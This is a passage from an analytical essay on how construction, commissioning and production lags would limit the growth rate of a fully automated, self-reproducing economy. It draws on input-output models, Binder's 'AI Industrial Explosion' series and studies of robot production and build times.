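At still higher A, the echoes stop fading. Their growth rates depend on A, since investment absorbs all the changes in output, while the trend grows only at (r − ρ)/σ. The 2016 convergence analysis assumes that every echo grows more slowly than the trend, and Bambi and colleagues check this numerically for each of their examples. For a fixed lag, the assumption fails once AT exceeds about 13 with σ = 2, or about 7 with σ = 4. At A = 100 and σ = 2, each crest would be about four times as large, relative to the trend, as the one before.

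Such swings can't continue, because the troughs would eventually require negative investment. Unless the economy started on its balanced path, consumption would have to absorb some of the fluctuations. With σ = 2 and a one-year lag, the limit corresponds to a doubling time of about nine months. Smooth consumption is therefore possible in an economy that doubles every year, but the results don't extend to one that doubles every few months.

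The negative link between growth and volatility also depends on why economies differ. An economy with a longer lag grows more slowly and its echoes last longer, which fits the evidence that Bambi cites. At A = 1, lengthening the lag from one year to two lowers growth from 0.27 to 0.20, and each crest is 18% as large as the one before rather than 7%. If economies have the same lag but one has more productive machines, the link reverses. Raising A from 1 to 10 triples growth and makes the echoes last much longer, so among highly automated economies with similar build times, the fastest-growing could also be the most volatile.

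## Many industries with different lags

An automated economy would have to build power stations, machine tools, chips and roads. These take very different amounts of time to build and can't replace one another. A factory that needs both chips and a power station can't start until the slower one is ready.

### Input-output tables and the fastest balanced growth

Economists use input-output tables to record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's August 2026 article, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns, so economists can calculate how much of every product it would take to expand the whole economy.

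Suppose an economy has only two industries, construction and machinery. The construction industry needs a stock of one structure and one machine for each structure it completes per year. The machinery industry needs a stock of 1.5 structures and half a machine for each machine it produces per year. Nothing wears out, and neither industry uses up materials.

If the economy produces 60 structures and 40 machines a year, it needs 60 × 1 + 40 × 1.5 = 120 structures and 60 × 1 + 40 × 0.5 = 80 machines. When it reinvests everything, each stock grows at 50% a year, so the proportions stay the same and the economy doubles every 17 months.

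This is its von Neumann growth rate, and no other mix of output can sustain faster growth. With 50 of each product a year, the machines would grow at 67% but the structures at only 40%, and there would soon be no buildings for the new machines.

With many industries, let x_j be the yearly output of industry j. For each unit of that output, industry j uses up u_ij of product i, loses d_ij of it to wear, and needs a stock k_ij of it as capital. Balanced growth at rate g then requires, for every product i,

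x_i = Σ_j (u_ij + d_ij + g·k_ij)·x_j.

The three terms are materials, replacements and expansion. When every industry depends directly or indirectly on every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that only one growth rate and one mix of outputs solve these equations with all outputs positive.

### Scaling each input by its lag

Now suppose product i starts work as capital T_i years after the economy makes it. The structures finished today go into industries that will be larger by a factor of e^(g·T_i) when those structures come into use, so the economy has to make that many times more of them:

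x_i = Σ_j (u_ij + d_ij + g·k_ij·e^(g·T_i))·x_j.

The unknown g now also appears inside an exponential, and the usual way to find it is to guess a value, solve for a new one, and repeat. If structures in the two-industry economy have a one-year lag and machines have none, the first guess can be the no-lag rate of 0.5. Multiplying the requirements for structures by e^0.5, or 1.65, and solving the ordinary problem again gives 0.364. Multiplying the original requirements by e^0.364 instead gives 0.398, and the next two rounds give 0.389 and 0.392. The sequence settles at 0.391, a doubling time of 21 months.

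The lag also raises construction from 60% of output to 67%, because the economy has to start more structures to have enough of them finished. An economy can therefore make up for a slow industry by enlarging it, but this leaves less output for everything else.

### When a small part of the cost is slow

How much can one slow input matter if it is cheap? Suppose 5% of the cost of new capital has a lag of three years, the other 95% has a lag of three months, and production needs both in fixed proportions. With no wear, growth satisfies

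g·(0.95·e^(0.25g) + 0.05·e^(3g)) = a.

This is the rule for instalments from the earlier section, with inputs in place of payments.

At a = 1, the economy would grow at 0.82 a year if everything took three months. The slow 5% lowers that to 0.67, so the doubling time rises from about 10 months to 12. At a = 10, the slow 5% lowers growth from 3.8 to 1.5 a year, and the doubling time rises from 66 days to 164.

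The slow part makes up a much larger share of current spending than of cost, because the economy has to order it three years ahead, for a much larger capital stock. At a = 1 it takes 25% of the spending on new capital, and at a = 10 it takes 78%. Its share passes half at a growth rate of about 1.07 a year, or a doubling time of just under eight months.

Averaging the lags hides this. The average lag in the example is 4.7 months, which gives growth of 0.75 at a = 1 and 3.1 at a = 10 in the fixed-lag equation. The second figure is twice the true rate.

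In the fast economy, making the slow part cheaper doesn't help much either. If it were 1% of the cost rather than 5%, growth at a = 10 would be only 1.95. Cutting its lag from three years to one, with its share of the cost still at 5%, would raise growth to 3.1.

### Binder's model of an automated American economy

Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, is the most detailed attempt to put real industries into these equations. In the first part, revised on 9 May 2026, he calculates the von Neumann growth rate from US government data. He combines the 2017 input-output tables, the latest available at full detail, with official figures for each industry's capital and depreciation. The calculation covers 398 industries, although he writes in his August article that the tables track 402. The difference probably arises because the calculation keeps only products that match an industry.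 He also counts public roads, water systems and power utilities, which raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

In this model, AI and robots do all the work, the economy doesn't trade, every industry keeps its 2017 production methods, and all output goes back into growth. Compared with today's economy, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

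Growth then depends heavily on how many hours the plants run, because a factory that runs twice as long needs half as much capital for each unit it makes. Binder considers four levels of use. The lowest is current use, as measured by surveys, and the next is full production within existing shifts. The third is emergency operation, with plants staffed day and night as in wartime mobilization but still stopping for maintenance. The highest is an unattainable maximum with no stops.

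Labor isn't free even with full automation. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000 and assumes that, by working nearly all the time, it replaces about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, its work is worth $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. For the computing, he uses an estimate that a computer performing 10^15 operations a second could match a human brain, though the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. An eight-chip server, at about $425,000 including its share of the data center, would then replace about 130 workers. For each dollar of yearly wages that automation replaces, the economy needs about 5 cents of data centers, plus about 10 cents of robots if the work is physical.

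| How fully plants run | Growth with free labor | With robots and computing | With both at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full production in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency operation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Earlier sections used the figure of 0.79. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. The calculation assumes that wear depends only on age, so running a machine longer doesn't wear it out sooner. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, the emergency rates would be about 2.5 percentage points lower and the rates in the last row about 9 points lower.

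In his August article, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would have no significant effect on growth. His own table doesn't really support that, since at emergency use such a rise lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. He may mean that the economy would still grow extremely fast by present standards.

The choice of energy matters about as much. Doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. Most cheap oil would be gone by the time the economy had quadrupled, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Growth is 0.45 with the whole grid on solar panels and four-hour batteries at projected 2030 costs, and 0.50 with nuclear power. These rates don't yet include lags.

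### Two lags in Part 1

For the lags, *The AI Industrial Explosion* first divides capital into structures, about 49% of the total by value, and everything else. The table gives growth rates at emergency use for several combinations of lags.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1.2 months | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
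| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

For a six-month structure lag and a 1.2-month equipment lag, the table gives 0.66, but Binder quotes 0.63 for the same case in the third part of the series. The table is probably right, because the two-part equation gives 0.65 with 49% of the cost at six months, the rest at 1.2 months and a = 0.79. The difference is small, since the two values correspond to doubling times of 12.6 and 13.2 months.

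The simple two-part equation comes close to the results of the 398-industry model. Even with a two-year structure lag and no equipment lag, it gives 0.46, against 0.49 in the table. At these growth rates, the effect of the lags depends mostly on what share of the capital has a long lag and how long that lag is.

Binder treats the lag as about half the construction time, the shortcut tested earlier, so a six-month lag corresponds to about a year of building. Most factories take one to two years to build today. The fastest large ones take about six months, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could plausibly build structures in three to six months.

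If mining and fuel costs double, and the lags are six months for structures and one month for equipment, the economy grows at a rate of 0.59 per year with plants at emergency use, doubling in 14 months. With plants running every hour, it grows at 0.95 per year and doubles in 9 months. A standard model of how people trade present against future consumption gives rates of 0.32 and 0.57 for the two cases.

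The August article is less specific. In it, Binder says the economy doubles in well under two years with delays included, and every 20 months if it reinvests half its output. Halving the no-lag rate of 0.79 gives 21 months, close to the 20-month figure. The two-part equation gives about 23 months with lags of six months and 1.2 months.

### Interest that the data already include

Measured capital costs already include some of the cost of waiting. A company that spends money on a two-year project has to finance it until it starts earning, which adds about 10% to the cost at 5% interest. If the figures for capital include that 10%, then multiplying them by the full e^(gT) counts part of the wait twice.

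Binder therefore argues for counting only the part of the growth rate above the market interest rate, r₀. The correct factor is then e^((g − r₀)T), which equals one when the two rates are equal. With g = 0.5, r₀ = 0.05 and a two-year lag, the factor is 2.46, compared with 2.72 without subtracting r₀.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* says in an appendix that the correction can be ignored in practice because growth is so much faster than interest. The two-part equation mostly supports this. The correction raises growth from 0.65 to 0.66 with lags of six months and 1.2 months, and from 0.46 to 0.48 with a two-year lag on structures and none on equipment.

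### A lag for each industry, but no queues

In the third part of the series, Binder replaces the two lags with a separate lag for each product. Heavy-process industries such as metals, refining and chip making also get a commissioning lag, the time between finishing a plant and running it properly. Part 1 delays only the capital that expands the economy, while Part 3 also delays replacements and the materials that industries use every day, because steel takes time to make and ship whatever its use.

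The lags come from physical production times. Assembling an aircraft takes 9 to 12 months, building a ship's hull takes 12 months, and an advanced chip takes about 90 days to make. Steel takes three days, and aluminum and cement take about a week each. For an economy run by advanced AI, Binder removes all regulatory time and shortens physical stages to the fastest demonstrated times, often about a third of the usual time. He doesn't shorten some steps, such as curing concrete, because chemistry limits their speed.

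With these shortened lags and the 2017 production methods, growth is 0.68 a year, so the extra detail changes little.

Customers can wait much longer for delivery than production takes. A power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one. Binder leaves out this wait because it depends on the length of the queue, which more transformer factories would shorten without changing the three-month latency. Leaving it out is sensible for long-run growth because, in balanced growth, transformer factories multiply as fast as everything else, so the queue doesn't have to lengthen relative to output.

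But it is hard to avoid queues while running plants almost all the time. Demand varies, and when it suddenly rises, a factory without spare capacity has to make customers wait. Little's overloaded server is an extreme case. Binder's main results assume emergency use throughout, which leaves little slack. Even a well-planned economy would probably have some waiting, which would make the real lags somewhat longer than his.

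### Faster production methods

Most of Part 3 is about production methods, because the 2017 ones suit an economy with expensive workers and cheap capital. Once machines do the work, companies no longer need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Removing what exists only for human workers raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88. Binder then adds better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and methods that use more labor and less capital. These changes raise growth to between 1.28 and 1.41.

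He also looks for such methods in the past. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per ton. That would be an advantage again if robot labor cost about 8% of today's wages, as he estimates. In one version of his model, each of 97 comparable products can be made with the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. With most of the other changes also applied, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year. His central estimate for the maximum growth rate is 1 to 2 a year.

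This range assumes the shortened lags, and it is more sensitive to them than the Part 1 estimates are. For a rough idea of how much more, suppose in the two-part equation that half the capital is structures with a three-month lag and half is equipment with a one-month lag. Tripling both lags lowers a growth rate of 0.68 to 0.57, and one of 1.5 to 1.1. If construction were no faster than it is now, the middle of Binder's range would move close to the bottom.

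### Lags during the first few years

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the second part, Binder calculates how long the United States would take to reach that mix if it kept consumption at today's level. He follows electricity and other utilities, which grow slowly because they already make up a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital. The model has 71 industries and a maximum growth rate of 0.71 at emergency use.

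The output of utilities first doubles in 2.4 years with no lag, in about 4.1 years with a half-year lag on all new capital, and in 5.6 years with a one-year lag. The half-year lag therefore adds 1.7 years to the first doubling. By the fixed-lag equation, it would add only about 0.3 years to each doubling in balanced growth.

Lags slow the first doubling more than the second because the economy starts with too little machinery production. It must first build machine factories, then use their output to build power stations, and each step has its own lag. With half of output saved and a half-year lag, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

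Part 2 accounts for queues by limiting each industry's output to what its existing plants can make, rather than by treating queues as lags. A shortage of transformers, for example, would limit how many power stations the modeled economy can build that year. The long-run calculation leaves queues out.

### Payback times as upper limits

The fourth part is about how fast an economy could grow with technology that nobody has deployed yet. Binder can't fill in a complete input-output table for such an economy, so he uses a limit that requires looking at only one sector at a time.

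The energy payback time of solar panels limits how fast an economy can grow. In an all-electric economy powered by current panels, it is 1.57 years, counting the energy used by all the suppliers, so growth can't exceed 1/1.57, or 0.64 a year, even if nothing else constrains it. Every sector has a payback time measured in its own product, and each one limits the growth of the whole economy.

With current technology, most of these limits are very loose. Without whatever serves only human workers, the whole economy can grow at 1.15 a year before accounting for lags. Oil and gas extraction has a payback time of 0.11 years, which limits growth to 9 a year, and the limit from machine tools is 12.6. The combined cost of all the products that each industry needs from the others is what slows the economy, and no sector's demand for its own product comes close to doing so. In the solar case, however,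 the actual maximum is 0.48, fairly close to the limit of 0.64.

Binder then designs a solar power system for fast reproduction, with panels like agricultural plastic film, iron-air batteries and a service life of one year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission, the system takes about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it. When the factories that make it are also included, the shortest doubling time is 13 days without lags and 16 days with them. With lags, the shortest doubling times for his four designs range from 9 to 23 days.

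The lags in this calculation average only a couple of days, but they have a large effect because growth is so fast. In the simplest design, which has no storage or transmission and leaves out factories, an average lag of 1.8 days lowers the energy limit from 210 a year to 109. A single fixed lag of 1.8 days would give about 118. The true figure is lower because the inputs have different lags and the panel needs all of them.

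These numbers are upper limits for energy production and don't predict how fast an economy would grow. The design depends on a type of solar cell that isn't yet in large-scale production, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could multiply more slowly than energy.

### How solid are the estimates?

The most important assumption is full automation, and Binder doesn't try to estimate when or whether it will happen. In the August article, he argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move over from the other 19 tasks. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years. The 20-fold figure is the most favorable case, because it assumes that all the displaced workers can learn the remaining task.

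The Part 1 estimate is conservative in using 2017 methods, since an automated economy would surely find better ones. But it could be too optimistic if new plants cost more than old ones for the same output, for example because the best sites or ores are gone. Binder's separate calculations for mining suggest that most metals wouldn't be much of a constraint over the first few doublings.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* covers 398 industries, but the government reports capital for only about 70 broad ones, so the paper gives each narrow industry the same ratio of capital to output as the broad one it belongs to. Binder says he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than the main text. In Part 3, the limits on how far companies could cheapen each type of equipment are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements. These limits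 affect the range of 1 to 2 a year but not the estimates in Part 1.

As a check, Binder repeats the free-labor calculation for 18 wealthy countries, dividing each economy into 45 industries. Growth ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data look unreliable. The result is therefore unlikely to come from an oddity in the American tables. But the method is the same for every country, and no outside researcher seems to have replicated the work yet.

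Vasco Grilo, who reposted a Forethought podcast interview with Binder in September 2026, wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. This is a fair description of what a maximum growth rate can show.

### Would chip plants hold everything back?

One commenter on the series had expected cutting-edge chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, though probably not enough to prevent quite fast growth. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the capital to be the main obstacle, even at pessimistic prices, and that an economy can compensate for long lead times by making the sector larger. The commenter doubted that spending could expand such a complicated industry so fast, and suggested that the problem might appear only after several doublings.

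Both the share and the lag are uncertain. Electronics makes up 6.4% of output in Binder's maximum-growth economy, and chip plants are only part of the capital behind it, so 5% of all capital is probably a high guess. But in his data, chip makers have the same ratio of capital to output as electronics companies in general, which very likely understates the cost of chip plants. He acknowledges that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

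Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* lists expanding chip fabrication capacity among projects that take multiple years. Binder's Part 3 includes the 90-day production cycle and a commissioning period for new plants, but shortens both to about a third of their length.

The two-part example can show what happens if he is wrong about the lag. Suppose chip plants take three years and everything else takes three months.

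| Zero-lag rate (a) | Growth if everything takes 3 months | If chip plants are 1% of capital and take 3 years | If they are 5% and take 3 years | Share of spending on the slow 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 20% |
| 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 56% |
| 10 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 78% |

In the first row, which uses Binder's main no-lag estimate from Part 1, even the pessimistic case adds only about two months to a one-year doubling time. At that speed, he is right to reply that the economy can compensate by building more chip plants, which takes a fifth of all investment.

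The second row starts from the top of the range in Part 3. In the pessimistic case, the doubling time rises from about four months to seven, and chip plants take more than half of all investment. They wouldn't stop growth, but their build time would matter more than almost anything else about the economy. So the commenter's worry is more serious the faster one expects everything else to grow.

The table assumes balanced growth, with the right number of plants already under construction. That wouldn't be true at the beginning. If plants take three years to build, companies have already started all the ones that will open in the next three years, and extra spending can't add to them. Chips could be scarce for that period even if they never slowed long-run growth.

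AI might also shorten the lag. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by someone who works on improving chip yields, suggests that AI could design and plan facilities ten times as fast and do engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times as fast. How much this would shorten the whole lag depends on how much of it is spent on such work. If design and engineering made up half of a three-year lag and came to take almost no time, a year and a half would remain. In the second row of the table, with chip plants at 5% of capital, growth would then be 1.6 instead of 1.2.

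Another commenter asked whether the problem concerns all chips or only the most advanced ones, which depend on lithography machines that are very hard to make. If older chips would do, the economy could avoid the slow plants by paying more. Suppose the older chips need plants that cost ten times as much for the same amount of computing but take only three months to build. Switching to them would lower growth from 0.57 to 0.48 at a = 0.79, but raise it from 1.2 to 1.5 at a = 3.3 and from 1.5 to 3.1 at a = 10.

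## Build times today and the cost of shortening them

A carmaker can build a factory in China in well under a year, while a similar factory in most Western countries takes two years or more. Owners can also shorten construction by paying for more crews or night work. At today's interest rates they have little reason to spend much on this, but they would have more reason in an economy that doubled every year.

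### How long factories take

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They start with past surges in demand. American fighter production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They then count the factories, workers and parts that robot makers would need, to find what would limit production.

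A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. These times include installing and testing the production line, which Denain and Rivière consider more important than putting up the building. Of the parts, precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb, limit production most. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, compared with roughly 16,000 in 2025.

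If demand surges at the end of 2027, past surges suggest that output could reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. But companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, so Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. This delay may explain most of the reduction. Growing from 200,000 a year to between 10 and 30 million in three years means multiplying output by about 3.7 to 5.3 every year, so losing one year of growth would leave output at roughly 3 to 6 million.

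The study excludes robots that build robots, because they would matter only after companies had deployed many capable ones. It also assumes that people run the whole expansion. Its production forecasts therefore describe an industry that draws money and workers from a much larger economy, and they can't serve as doubling times for an economy that reproduces itself. The factory build times are more useful for that purpose. Conversion times are less useful, because once the old car plants have all been converted, every doubling needs new buildings.

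Published build times for Tesla's Shanghai factory differ, presumably because the sources chose different start and end points. Binder gives 168 days, Denain and Rivière give eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives ten months. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd says Tesla's large factories take about two years to build, which is closer to the Western figure.

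The figures above all come from a few well-known plants. In *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, Fernandes and Rigato (2025) measured nearly 43,000 completed construction projects in India, including steel plants, canals and offices. The median project took 2.5 years from announcement to completion, and one in ten took ten years or more. Manufacturing projects were among the quickest. These times include months after the announcement when nobody was building, but leaving out unfinished projects probably makes the figures too low. Projects that cost ten times as much took about 50% longer. Building several small plants instead of one large one might therefore allow faster growth, if the small ones weren't much less efficient.

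### What these build times allow

The table applies the formula for evenly spread payments, g = ln(1 + aB)/B, to the build times, assuming no wear. The lowest value of a, 0.8 a year, is close to Binder's no-lag estimate for an automated economy with 2017 production methods. A value of 2 matches the return on a robot in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation. The highest, 8.7, corresponds to the six-week payback time of Binder's robot. The 8.7 figure leaves out the factories, mines and power stations behind the robot, so it is far too high for a whole economy using present technology.

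Each entry gives the doubling time and the tighter limit, meaning the one where a 1% improvement would raise growth more.

| Build time | a = 0.8 | a = 2 | a = 8.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 4 months | 4 weeks |
| 6 months (fastest in China) | 12 months, productivity | 6.0 months, productivity | 2.5 months, about equal |
| 9 months | 13 months, productivity | 6.8 months, productivity | 3.1 months, build time |
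| 1 year (slower end of usual in China) | 14 months, productivity | 7.6 months, productivity | 3.7 months, build time |
| 2 years (West) | 17 months, productivity | 10 months, about equal | 5.7 months, build time |

Build time becomes the tighter limit when aB rises above about 3.9, where the economy doubles in 44% of the build time. At a = 0.8, productivity is the tighter limit even with Western build times, but differences in build time still add up. At a = 0.8, an economy that built in six months would double its size relative to one that built in two years about every three and a half years, and at a = 2, about every 14 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that if any country waived permits and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

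### Growth without a factory bottleneck

In rough calculations of how fast physical output could grow, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, ignoring permits. In their example, automated factories could double their number in two years if all of them built more factories, but only 75% do. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, so it doubles in about two and a half years.

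They then suppose that factory construction is not the bottleneck. A robot running almost nonstop works about five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year, so they value its work at $250,000 a year. It costs $100,000 to buy and perhaps $25,000 a year to run. They round the return to 200% a year and conclude that the robot pays for itself in under six months, which would let the number of robots double in that time.

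Most of the difference between doubling times of two and a half years and six months comes from productivity rather than the time it takes to build factories. The factory example has aB = 0.75 and B = 2 years, so a is only 0.375. Even if those factories took no time to build, they would need 22 months to double. The robots have a = 2, more than five times as much, partly because their price doesn't include the cost of building the factory that made them. Forethought raised the same problem about its own robot estimate.

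Like Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the payback time as the doubling time. This is right only if each robot, with its share of a factory, takes about six months to build. They add that robots could multiply faster than they pay for themselves, because such high returns would attract outside money until the market was saturated. But outside money can speed up growth only in the early years, as it does in Denain and Rivière's forecasts.

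### What a shorter lag is worth

So far the lag has been a fixed number, but owners can often shorten it by spending more. To see how much more they should spend, return to the case where they pay the whole cost T years before a machine starts work. Let c be the cost of a machine relative to its present cost. A machine that costs c times as much lowers the zero-lag growth rate from a to a/c, so

g + δ = (a/c)·e^(−gT).

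Growth is fastest when c·e^(gT) is lowest. This quantity is the cost of a machine on the day it starts work, including the growth the money could have earned elsewhere during the wait. Cutting the lag by x years is therefore worthwhile if it multiplies c by less than e^(gx).

For small changes, a 1% cut in the lag T is worth paying up to gT% more per unit of capital, where g is the growth rate. With a one-year lag, that is 0.7% more at a growth rate of 0.7 and 3% more at a growth rate of 3, but only 0.05% more for an ordinary company that pays 5% interest. To halve a one-year lag, the company should pay at most 2.5% more, while it would be worth paying up to 42% more at a growth rate of 0.7 and about four and a half times as much at a growth rate of 3.

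These figures assume that owners reinvest everything. If they consume some of their income, the return on capital, r, replaces g, because that is what their money could earn elsewhere. In the earlier example with A = 1 and a one-year lag, people chose growth of 0.27 a year but earned a return of 0.57, so a 1% cut in the lag would be worth 0.57% to them. Paying in instalments makes speed less valuable, since much of the money is tied up for less than the full build time. With even payments over a one-year build, a 1% cut in build time is worth about 0.4% at a growth rate of 0.7 and 2.2% at a growth rate of 3.

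### What speed costs

There is good evidence that builders can work faster when someone pays them to, but much less on how cost rises with speed. Fernandes and Rigato cite the Pentagon, where crews worked around the clock and the cost rose from a budgeted $35 million to $63 million. Suppose, generously, that the whole 80% overrun paid for speed and that the building opened a year sooner as a result. Purely as an investment, the extra spending would have been worthwhile only at a return of at least ln 1.8, or 59% a year. The war justified the expense for the American government, but in an economy that doubled every 14 months, ordinary factories would earn that return.

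*Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) compared similar road contracts in California and found that work finished 30 to 40% faster when the state considered promised completion time in choosing a contractor. The benefit to commuters exceeded the extra amount the state paid. The work took less time mainly because the state had put a price on time, which suggests that normal build times are well above the physical minimum.

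Fernandes and Rigato also tested whether more expensive credit changes build times. From 2015, audits by India's central bank forced some commercial banks to set aside more money against bad loans, which reduced their lending. Firms that relied on those banks started fewer projects but finished existing ones faster. For a typical difference in exposure to those banks (one standard deviation), project starts fell by 7.5%, while the chance of completing an unfinished project in a given period rose by 6%.

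Their explanation is that a higher discount rate makes owners more impatient for income but also reduces the present value of income that is still far off. The first effect is stronger for projects near completion, so owners speed those up, while they may slow down projects they have only just begun. They also found this pattern in the data. A fast-growing economy would have high interest rates too, so its builders might delay early spending where they could and then rush to finish. But its projects would also earn far more than the Indian ones, which would encourage people to start more of them.

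### Growth when owners choose the lag

If faster growth pays for shorter lags, and shorter lags allow faster growth, the limit from a fixed lag may be too strict. A simple cost rule shows by how much. Suppose that cutting the lag by 1% always raises the cost by ε%, so that cost is proportional to 1/T^ε. Owners should keep shortening the lag until the last 1% is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when gT = ε. The best lag is therefore

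T = ε/g.

With ε = 0.5, halving the lag raises the cost by 41%, and the best lag is always about 72% of the doubling time. The table gives the growth rates with no wear, where a is the growth rate if there were no lag but building cost as much as it does with a one-year lag.

| a (per year) | Growth with a one-year lag | Growth with the best lag | Best lag | Growth if the lag can't go below 3 months |
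|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10.5 months | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.6 | 10 weeks | 2.6 |
| 100 | 3.39 | 12.2 | 15 days | 7.6 |

With a fixed lag, each tenfold increase in *a* adds a roughly constant amount to growth. If spending can shorten the lag, the same increase multiplies growth by 10^(1/(1+ε)), or about 4.6. Each tenfold increase goes back to adding a roughly constant amount only when the lag reaches a minimum that spending can't reduce. A three-month minimum makes almost no difference at *a* = 10, but it lowers growth by more than a third at *a* = 100.

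This cost rule probably understates the cost of very short lags. In Fernandes and Rigato's model, builders can work up to a natural rate at no extra cost, but beyond it the extra cost rises with the square of the additional speed. They mention workers getting in one another's way, overtime and rushed deliveries as possible reasons. Robots don't need overtime pay, but they can still get in one another's way. If costs rise like this, the first cuts in build time are cheap, but further cuts soon cost more than they are worth.

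### When to fell a tree

Economists have long treated the length of production as a choice. Fernandes and Rigato trace the idea to Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk in 1889. Knut Wicksell and Irving Fisher later made it precise, using goods that gain value with age, such as growing timber.

Suppose a tree is worth V(t) if its owner fells it at age t. Ignoring the value of the land, the owner wants to maximize V(t)·e^(−rt), where r is the interest rate. Setting the derivative to zero gives

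V′(t)/V(t) = r.

The owner should fell the tree when the growth rate of its value falls to the interest rate, because after that the money would earn more in the bank. If V(t) is proportional to e^(0.6√t), the value grows at a rate of 0.3/√t, so the best age is (0.3/r)² years. That is 100 years at 3% interest, 36 years at 5% and 9 years at 10%. At 70%, it is about two months, so nobody would plant trees for timber.

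The same condition applies to factories, with cost in place of value. A slower method has to save at least as much as the interest on the money it ties up. Fisher's forester takes the interest rate from the market, but in a self-reproducing economy the choice of building methods also determines the interest rate. Improvements in fast building methods raise the return on capital, which makes other slow methods uneconomic.

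### Equipment that wears out sooner

High growth also weakens the case for building things to last. Suppose two machines produce the same amount each year, but one lasts 30 years and the other lasts three. At 5% interest, the short-lived machine is worth only 18% as much. At a growth rate of 0.7 per year, it is worth 88% as much, so it is the better investment if it costs less than 88% as much to make. Replacing such machines would be a fairly small burden, because the economy would have been only 12% as large three years earlier. Over 30 years the economy would grow more than a billion-fold, so it would hardly matter whether the oldest machines still worked.

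The same comparison works for small changes in design. Firms today have presumably chosen how durable to make their capital at an interest rate, r₀, of about 5%. If they have chosen well, a design that is 1% cheaper adds just enough wear to cancel the saving. At a growth rate of g, the saving is larger than the cost of the extra wear by a factor of

(g + δ)/(r₀ + δ).

With g = 0.7, this factor is nearly nine for a building that wears out at 3.3% a year and about three for equipment that wears out at 25% a year. The potential gain is therefore larger for buildings than for equipment, which is already fairly short-lived. Binder discussed cheap, disposable infrastructure in an interview with Forethought.

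The calculation can't show how much cheaper designers could make capital by shortening its life. A foundation has to hold up the same load whether the building lasts five years or fifty, a power line needs enough metal to carry its current, and a furnace lining has to withstand the heat on its first day. Aircraft also have to meet safety rules. In the third part of Binder's series, a model without such limits makes capital implausibly cheap. With a limit for each type of capital, shorter-lived designs raise growth from 0.68 to a little under 0.85 a year, and about half the gain comes from buildings and other structures. The limits are Claude's estimates, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

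### Waits that money can't shorten

Some steps take time because of chemistry or biology, and concrete is the best-documented example. It hardens as cement reacts with water, and engineers commonly specify its strength at 28 days. But builders can continue before then, and they can use steel or concrete cast elsewhere in advance. Binder allows two weeks for precast concrete to cure, even in his scenario with advanced AI. Curing doesn't seem to be why factories take so long to build, since converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months even though the building is already there.

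The evidence is weaker for commissioning a finished plant. New furnace linings must dry and heat up gradually or they can crack, and chemical plants must condition their catalysts. Chip makers have to find and fix the causes of defective chips, which means waiting for one batch before they can improve the next. More crews don't help much with any of this. Binder bases his figures for today's commissioning lags in 19 industries on industry data. But the estimate that AI could cut those lags to about a third is a judgement, and nobody has demonstrated such a cut across all these industries.

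Production times are easier to check. Binder's figure of 90 days to make an advanced chip comes from references on the manufacturers TSMC and Intel. Growing cells for biological drugs takes 30 to 60 days, but drugs are not part of the reinvestment loop.

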